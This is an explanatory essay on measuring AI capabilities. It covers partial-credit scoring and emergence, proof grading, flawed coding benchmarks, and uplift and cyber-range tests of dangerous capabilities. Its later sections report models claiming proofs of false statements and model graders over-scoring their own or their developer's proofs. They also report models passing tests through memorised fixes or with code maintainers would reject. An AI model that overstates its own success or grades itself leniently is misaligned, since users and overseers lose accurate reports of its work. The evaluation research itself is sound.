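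The log-likelihood correctly reflects a rise in the model's chance of producing the right answer, from about one in 125 trillion to one in 1,000. A model has to learn the format before it can answer at all, but this improvement is not progress in adding. A tester can remove the effect of learning the format by comparing the probability of the correct digit only with the probabilities of the other nine, and the model makes no progress on that score.

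All-or-nothing scores can also reward answering in the right format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomly reset the upper layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and trained the model further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored close to 0%, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. A model could therefore gain 25 percentage points just by learning to choose an option.

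Log-likelihood is also complicated by the fact that the tester supplies the correct earlier digits before recording the probability of the next one. In 4567 + 5433, supplying the first digit reveals most of the solution. Every column except the units adds up to 9, so the answer begins with 1 only if a carry passes through all of them. Suppose a model can't work out whether this happens, and gives "9" a probability of 0.52 and "1" a probability of 0.48. Once the tester has supplied the 1, the other digits must all be zeros, and the model might give each zero a probability of 0.99.

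If the software draws each token at random, the model's chance of producing 10000 is the product of the five probabilities, 0.46. But the average probability per digit is 0.89, which makes the model look good at nearly every part of the sum even though it is guessing about the one thing that makes the sum difficult. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model starts with 9 and never gets the answer right.

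Log-likelihood also depends on the exact wording of the answer that the tester supplies. If the correct answer to a sum is 12,584, a model that writes it with a comma 95% of the time and without one 4% of the time is right 99% of the time. But if the tester supplies only the version without a comma, the model's log-likelihood is −3.2, about the same as for a model with a 4% chance of being right. The tester could add up the probabilities of both versions of the sum's answer, but nobody can list every correct version of a proof or a program.

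### Which score came first

The dispute is partly about timing, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance only after accuracy had jumped. In an online debate about their paper that began in May 2023, a defender of emergence called the substitute scores ad hoc. A supporter of partial credit replied that it is natural to want to reward a near miss. People may mark students' answers right or wrong mainly because it takes little effort and students don't report a probability for every possible answer.

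The supporter conceded that the multiple-choice grade was a fairly natural score, but thought exact match was less natural, so jumps in exact-match scores were of little interest. That seems right for long answers where small differences in wording don't matter. It is less convincing for addition, where exact match measures whether the sum is right.

Other researchers' use of edit distance also counts against the charge that it was invented to explain emergence away. Buszydlik and colleagues used it because language models work with strings of text and may get only some of a number's digits wrong. Zhou and colleagues used it because exact match was often not informative enough. Both studies came after the dispute began, but neither had a jump in performance to explain. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-Bench's builders had noticed earlier that some jumps disappeared under partial-credit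 scores.

The supporter predicted that progress on most benchmarks would keep looking smooth under edit distance and the Brier score. More than two years later, a critic asked what these scores had successfully predicted since.

The later evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues point to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which applied the Brier score to models of three sizes on two multiple-choice benchmarks and still found jumps, but these occurred as the models' loss fell during training, which isn't the same as a jump between smaller and larger models. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Even when measured by loss, learning changed abruptly both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose.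 These results show that partial credit doesn't always smooth out progress, but the supporter predicted smoothness only on most benchmarks.

Berti and colleagues also question the original evidence, finding some of the edit-distance curves for GPT-3 too irregular to call smooth. On the larger arithmetic test, accuracy on answers of three to five digits rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes, a jump that is easy to overlook on a logarithmic axis. They also object to the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used when they searched BIG-Bench for jumps. A set of scores counted as emergent only if its full range was more than 100 times the typical step between scores. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is only 8.5 times the typical step. Such a high cut-off makes it less surprising that most metrics showed no emergence.

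If edit distance also improved smoothly in new families of models, that would show that researchers hadn't picked it to suit one set of results, but not that it measures addition. Log-likelihood could rise smoothly in every new family even if the models learned only to write three digits, and so could many other quantities that have little to do with addition. Similarly, choosing accuracy in advance protects it from one kind of bias but doesn't make it a valid measure.

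### A score built from the hardest token

Zhao and colleagues started from exact match and looked for a continuous score that corresponds to it. An answer is fully right only if every token is right, so they took the loss on the token that the model finds hardest. For each problem, the tester records the loss on each token of the correct answer and keeps the largest:

error = average over all problems of max(loss on token 1, loss on token 2, ..., loss on token L)

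The next table shows why this can be better than log-likelihood. Two models must write a five-token answer, and the software always picks the most probable token. At one position, the second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.35 and a wrong token 0.6.

| | Probabilities of the correct tokens | Log-likelihood | Largest loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −1.12 | 0.22 | Right |
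| Second model | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.35, 0.99 | −1.09 | 1.05 | Wrong |

Log-likelihood gives a slightly better score to the model that gets the answer wrong, because its near-certainty about the four easy tokens makes up for the difficult one. Ranking the models by their largest loss on any single token puts the model that gets the answer right first. If the largest loss on a problem is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every correct token has a probability above 50%, so the model must write the whole answer correctly. Above that level, the model may or may not write it correctly, depending on how the remaining probability is distributed.

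So a partial-credit score can have a precise connection to success, which answers much of the objection that such scores are arbitrary. But the score can still improve when a model learns only the format of the answer. In the example with three-digit answers, the largest loss falls from 10.8 to 2.3 when the model learns to write digits, although it still can't add. The score also requires a single correct text, so it suits sums much better than essays or programs.

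Partial-credit scoring doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints about each digit's position. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made during training, yet at many sizes they split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that largely couldn't. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss.

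As model size increased, the share of models in the successful group mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on luck. The split between success and failure also appears in a continuous score that tracks success, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't create it in these experiments.

### Marks for real steps

Examiners have long given partial credit for mathematics without counting correct characters. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, each problem is worth seven points, and markers can award some of those points for substantial progress towards a proof.

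To see how this differs from edit distance, take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A proof might go as follows:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is even.
3. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is too.
4. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 6.

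An examiner might give these steps two, one, two and two marks. A student who completes only the first two steps gets three marks. Half the text is missing, but the student has proved that n³ − n is always even, which is part of the full proof. A second student's answer differs from the model proof by one word. In the third step, the student writes that one of any *two* consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. That is false, as 1 and 2 show, and the conclusion depends on it, so this student also gets three marks. A third student checks the claim for every n up to 1,000 and gets no marks, because the checks don't establish any step of the proof.

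Marks like these depend on what the student has shown, so the objection that they measure something else is much weaker. The weights are still somewhat arbitrary. If the third step were worth three marks and the first only one, the first and second students would each have two marks instead of three. But any reasonable weights would rank the complete proof first and the list of checks last.

Examiners can also avoid punishing one mistake several times by giving marks for later work that correctly follows from an earlier error, a practice known in some exams as "error carried forward". For 4567 + 5433, an examiner using it would count the answer 9990 as one forgotten carry instead of four wrong digits.

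An examiner using such a scheme has to understand the work, foresee different routes to the answer and recognise a valid step that isn't in the scheme. A proof by induction of the claim about n³ − n may never factorise the expression, but it deserves full marks. Adding up marks can also hide differences between contestants. Someone who gets three marks on each of seven problems has the same total as someone who solves three completely and gets nothing on the rest. The Olympiad makes some allowance for this by giving an honourable mention to contestants who miss a medal but solve at least one problem perfectly.

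A language model also may not take the steps in the marking scheme. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly depended on how many carries a sum required. When the numbers were written with commas, most of its remaining mistakes were off-by-one errors in the last digit of a three-digit chunk. Giving marks for each carry would assume a human method that the model may not have used. When a model writes out a proof, an examiner can at least judge whether the written steps are valid, however the model produced them.

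### What a valid partial-credit score needs

No score is valid for every purpose. Relative error is sensible for a model that estimates the cost of a building and misleading for one that has to calculate an exact bill. A tester who wants to use partial credit as a measure of a particular ability can check five things:

- Every correct answer should get full marks, and no wrong answer should. A log-likelihood tied to one wording fails this check if the model can express the same answer in another way.
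- The score shouldn't rise much when a model learns only the format or a shortcut. The tester can find out by scoring a program that writes random numbers of the right length, or one that rounds before multiplying. If such a program does well, the score needs a new baseline or a different rule.
- Credit should correspond to something that helps to complete the task, such as a valid step in a proof or a draft that takes less time to finish. Matching characters may be a sign of this, but the tester needs to look at a sample of answers to be sure.
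- Irrelevant choices, such as how a model splits numbers into tokens, shouldn't change which model comes out ahead. Where the weights are a matter of judgement, the tester can vary them and see whether the ranking changes.
- Among models that all fail, a higher score should go with a better chance of succeeding after further training or with a little help. The tester should fix the scoring rule before collecting the results, then check it on models that had no part in choosing it.

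## Whether passing the test means the task was done

Exact match rarely goes wrong on a sum, because the test accepts 12584 and nothing else. Proofs and programs have no single correct text, so the tester has to choose a check, and the check can fail in two ways. It can accept work that doesn't do the task (a false positive) or reject work that does (a false negative). If a model truly succeeds at a rate s, and the check accepts a share a of its failures and rejects a share r of its successes, then

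measured success rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Suppose a test passes 10% of failed attempts and rejects 15% of successful ones. A model that never does the task then scores 10%, and one that always does it scores 85%. Each 10-point rise in the true success rate adds 7.5 points to the score. Constant error rates therefore make progress look slower, but they can't make steady progress look like a jump. If the error rates change from one model to the next, the curve of scores can take almost any shape.

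Wei's first premise, that a measure should track the outcome people want, therefore applies to pass marks as well as to partial credit.

### Right answers with wrong arguments

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for top high-school students, illustrates how much this can leave out. Contestants had to find, with proof, every positive whole number k for which

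(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + ... + C(n,n)^k)/(n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is all even k. Setting n = 2 gives (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even, so one line rules out the odd numbers. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. Someone who wrote that one line and guessed the rest would pass a final-answer test, but would get few marks, if any, from an Olympiad examiner.

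In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade full proofs by 11 reasoning models on the six problems of this contest. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, before the solutions could have entered any training data, and added five more later. Each model attempted each problem four times. All four graders had been on a national Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them independently marked each solution out of seven.

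The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8 and 10.3, and the other seven models scored 2 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven got full marks. On problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a clearly marked final answer, which can lead models to produce one even when the problem doesn't call for it.

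*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes a similar study from 2025, which compared answers and arguments on 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

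Those results are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same two institutions as *Proof or Bluff?*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Its table compares four models on that contest, on competitions graded only on the final answer, and on BrokenArXiv. For BrokenArXiv, researchers alter statements from recent papers to make them false, then ask the model to prove them. The model succeeds if it doesn't claim to have a proof.

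| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it didn't claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The problems differ from column to column, so comparisons between columns are only rough. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as good as GPT-5.4 on final answers but earned half as many marks for its proofs. The last column gives a reason not to rely on a model's own report of success. In 2025 the models almost always claimed to have solved the Olympiad problems, and a year later most still claimed to have proved statements that have no proof.

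How often a right answer rests on a wrong argument also depends on which errors count. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers given by three small models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified the errors in 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Eight errors were in exploratory reasoning or were corrected before the model concluded, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. An engineer who needs a number can ignore most of these errors, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the method may not be able to. A correct final answer is therefore good evidence that a model can find answers, but much weaker evidence that it can justify them.

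### What a proof checker guarantees

Passing the test comes closest to meaning the task was done when the task is to write a proof in Lean, the language OpenAI's system used for its Navier–Stokes proof. A Lean proof is computer code in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, so readers don't have to trust the author.

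People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof of it with n = 0. Impossible assumptions cause similar trouble. Anything is true of every whole number above 5 and below 3, because there are no such numbers. These mistakes are much harder to see in a statement that rests on dozens of new definitions than in a single line.

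*Beyond Benchmarks* divides this work between people and machines in ArXivLean, a test of 41 problems from recent papers. A language model translated each statement into Lean, and a human expert checked the translation. A tool named Comparator then made sure that models hadn't exploited Lean's syntax to change the statement's meaning. The best score was 17.1%, or seven problems.

That score shows that passing in Lean is far better evidence than failing about whether a model can prove a result. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that reached it, got 74.1% on a separate set of research questions with checkable final answers. Many of the ArXivLean problems involve mathematics that nobody has written in Lean, and a single problem can require thousands of lines of code. A model may therefore have a valid proof but be unable to formalize it. Petrov and colleagues add that a minor error can make an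 otherwise valid formal proof fail. The obstacle is shrinking. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Without a formal proof, experts have to judge whether an answer is correct, and the line between passing and failing is less clear. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems and paid specialists to grade the answers. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the standard journals use when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were borderline, so the best system's result was "six or seven" out of ten, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. With only ten problems, one disputed proof moves the success rate by ten percentage points.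 The graders also found many missing citations, which checking the logic would not catch.

### Tests that reject working code

Software tests check only the cases that someone thought to write down, though they look almost as objective as Lean. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but can't see the tests. It passes if its change satisfies the tests for the new behaviour and breaks none of the old ones.

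OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark in 2024 to weed out unfair problems, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

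- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
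- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, and the audit concentrated on ones that a strong model found hard. The flawed problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that score.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or problem texts from memory. So the benchmark's error rates differed between models, and a rising score could partly reflect how much of the benchmark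 a model had seen in training.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI put the share of problematic tasks at between 5% and 10%, although it labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. METR was checking whether the tests had rejected valid work, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct fix. Such a test does not affect the result when the fix is wrong anyway.

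OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

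### What maintainers would merge

A change can pass every test and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, who have to work with the code afterward. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged (accepted into their code).

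The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem at all.

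METR's smaller study from 2025 used 18 much larger tasks, and none of the AI changes it reviewed was fit to merge. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the new sample, so there was more to get wrong.

METR doesn't conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the style problems. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

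METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. Such a gap could appear even if maintainers accepted a constant share of the changes that pass. If they accept half, a 20-point gain on the tests becomes a 10-point gain in acceptances, although both have grown by the same proportion.

### A benchmark built around the merge decision

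Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to pass or fail solutions by whether a maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution passes if it meets all the "blockers", the criteria a maintainer would insist on before merging. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability.

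Each task author checked for both kinds of error by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. On open-ended tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

One task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place, so the maintainer made this a blocker. Whether the agent did the task depends on whether the person who asked for it only runs the program or also maintains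 it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all is scored by the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. The overall score is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing solutions, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. If passing solutions averaged 85%, an overall score of 49.1% would mean that 58% of solutions passed.

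The standard may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the original. Outsiders can't easily check the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

FrontierCode gives partial credit only above the pass mark. Its scores therefore separate excellent work from barely acceptable work without rewarding changes that a maintainer would refuse. They can't show progress among agents that never clear the blockers, which is the kind of progress the dispute over emergence was first about.

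### Better pass marks and the burden on partial credit

OpenAI's complaint that tests reject correct fixes assumes that a fix can be correct even if it fails the tests. METR's comparison with maintainers and the Olympiad graders' objections to unsupported answers also assume that success is separate from passing the test. These findings count against unit tests and final answers as criteria for success, but they don't settle whether success is the right thing to measure. An objection to measuring success would have to rest on work that is valuable even when it doesn't succeed, such as a draft that someone can quickly repair.

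Partial credit doesn't remove the faults in a test. Even if a tester scores a change by the share of tests it passes, a correct fix without a function named `get_annotation` would gain nothing from a test file that imports that function, because the import fails before any test in the file can run.

Human ratings of progress can show the same gap as a yes-or-no decision. METR's maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being fit to merge, from 0 to 100%. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

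Part marks for proofs are useful only if the marker is accurate. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking schemes and correct solutions for the 2025 Olympiad and asked them to grade the proofs. o3-mini awarded its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human experts gave them 0.9. o4-mini was closer to the experts overall, but it gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41% more points than the human marks justified.

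Model graders have since improved, though unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4's marks on the 2026 contest were almost identical to the final marks after human review. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, compared with a final mark of 47.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own 85.7%, compared with 74.4%. Lean would avoid this bias, but it only accepts or rejects a proof. A tester could give part marks for each intermediate result that Lean accepts, but would have to judge how much each one contributes to the proof.

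## Whether dangerous capabilities are all-or-nothing

Wei argued for all-or-nothing scores using outcomes that people want, but the same argument applies to outcomes they want to prevent. A weapon that doesn't work kills nobody, and an attack on a power station that never reaches its controls doesn't cut off the power. If only a working weapon or a completed attack does harm, a smooth curve in some other quantity is reassuring only if someone knows where on the curve the harm begins.

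In the 2023 online debate about Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, one participant complained of not knowing at what perplexity a model could develop new pathogens. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the loss of 0.26 in the addition example is a perplexity of about 1.3. A developer may be able to predict the next model's perplexity accurately without knowing what that model could help someone do.

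Another participant wrote that people might be fine with an AI that could design up to 90% of a pathogen, "but very dead at 100%". The participant was still hopeful about partial credit, because researchers might be able to anticipate the danger if they could find a continuous measure that rises with a dangerous ability.

A supporter of partial credit added that a good hacking benchmark should make progress in hacking predictable too. The supporter conceded that nobody had built one, but researchers have since built several.

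What causes harm, what gives warning of it and what should trigger action are separate questions. A river does damage when it tops its banks, but a gauge can show the water rising long before that. The level at which a mayor should order an evacuation depends on how fast the river is rising and how long people need to leave. Similarly, the argument that only completed attacks cause harm doesn't show that measures of partial progress are useless as warnings, or that people should wait to act until a model can complete an attack.

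### Help with part of the work

The argument is incomplete even as an account of harm, because a person can supply what a model lacks. In a project with three stages that must all succeed, for example, the person can do the stages they are better at and leave the rest to the model.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Model A alone | 20% | 60% | 10% | 1% |
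| Model B alone | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Person with model A | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| Person with model B | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Model A almost always fails on its own, yet it raises this person's chance of success from 4% to 49%. Model B barely helps, because it is good at what the person can already do. A tester who measured only how often each model completes the whole project on its own would rank B as more dangerous. Partial credit wouldn't correct the mistake, since B averages 65% over the three stages and A averages 30%.

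If a model can do 90% of the work of making a pathogen, how dangerous it is depends on the remaining 10%. If the rest is routine for a trained biologist, the model is already dangerous in that biologist's hands. If nobody can do the rest, the model may add little to what a textbook offers. To measure how much the model helps, a tester has to compare what people achieve with it and without it. Safety researchers call the difference uplift.

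Some would-be users have expertise to contribute. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

Repeated attempts can also make success likely when each attempt has a low chance of working, but an attacker doesn't always get many tries. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then close the way in, and a failed laboratory procedure can use up weeks. Repetition is a bigger worry when failures take little time or money and go unnoticed.

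Harm can also be partial. An intruder who never reaches the main target may still copy private files along the way. The argument that dangerous capabilities are all-or-nothing is strongest for weapons that either work or don't, and weaker for cyberattacks that do damage at several points.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that model the stages of building a virus from its genetic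 sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was all-or-nothing, so participants succeeded only if they completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI and five without it completed all three. Hong and colleagues also recorded success on each task and set an intermediate milestone for each.

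| | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |

Too few people finished for the first row to show that AI didn't help. The data are compatible with any effect between AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

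Results on the separate tasks suggest that AI helped modestly with some of the work, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in 40, but this was one of several comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

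The step-by-step results look the most favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. They conclude that step-by-step measures show effects of AI that success rates do not show.

This evidence is weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds, because the 21 results are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Some of the steps also required little skill, such as starting a task or requesting materials. In the DNA task, people with AI sent their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

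The milestones were not always necessary steps toward completing a task. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus but only 10 reached that task's milestone, so at least four finished the task without reaching it. The pass mark was not a natural threshold either. After the study, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered it to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to meet the first one.

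Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who produced the virus but missed the main outcome must have failed to assemble the DNA. That happened to 10 of the 14 people who produced the virus with AI and 4 of the 9 who produced it without. AI seems to have helped more people through the virus task but not through the DNA task, for which the models often gave wrong sequences. AI resembled model B in the earlier example, which improves stages that weren't holding the person back.

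Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including an introductory one on measuring liquids, in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helps modestly, and it is unlikely to have a large effect on a typical novice.

But a harmful project needs only one success, and an average over 77 people is weak evidence of what the most capable of them can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The study also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

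### Steps towards a simulated break-in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers can record how far a model gets and whether it finishes.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed the institute's simulated industrial control system exercise. By mid-May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos had reportedly completed it in about three of ten attempts.

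UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives both kinds of score for newer models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last column is our calculation of how often each model would finish if it had the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps.

| | Average step reached | Full completions | Expected completions if all steps were equally hard |
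|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 25% |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best | 80% |

Both scores rank the models in the same order, but the average step count is more informative about weak models because it includes progress made in failed attempts. A model with an 8% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row 43% of the time, and a tester who counted only completions could record it as harmless. An average of 11 steps makes that conclusion look unsafe.

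A model's average can overstate how far it usually gets. One of Kimi K3's ten attempts reached the end, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Kimi K3 and the leading models also completed the task somewhat less often than would be expected if every step were equally hard, perhaps because the later steps are harder. With ten attempts each, the difference could be chance, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

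The two scores differ more on ExploitBench, a second test in the same assessment. Models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, and they earn credit for milestones along the way. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

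On the all-or-nothing measure, Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 at taking full control through these flaws, though its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. It finished the network exercise once. An attacker can choose whichever route works, so a zero on one dangerous task is poor evidence that a model is safe on the others.

Completing the full exercise is also only a surrogate for the real harm, which is a successful attack on a real company. UK AISI / CAISI point out that the simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the target that its designers put there on purpose. The model also starts with access to the network. Those who insist on measuring the real outcome should be cautious about full completions for the same reason they are cautious about step counts.

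Testers can't measure catastrophic harm before it happens, except by attacking real networks or building real weapons, so they have to rely on surrogates that stop short of it. This is the main difference from Wei's addition example, where a tester can check directly whether a model gets thousands of sums right. Testers still need surrogates, so the safety argument only supports choosing ones that are close to the harm.

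### Anthropic's biology thresholds

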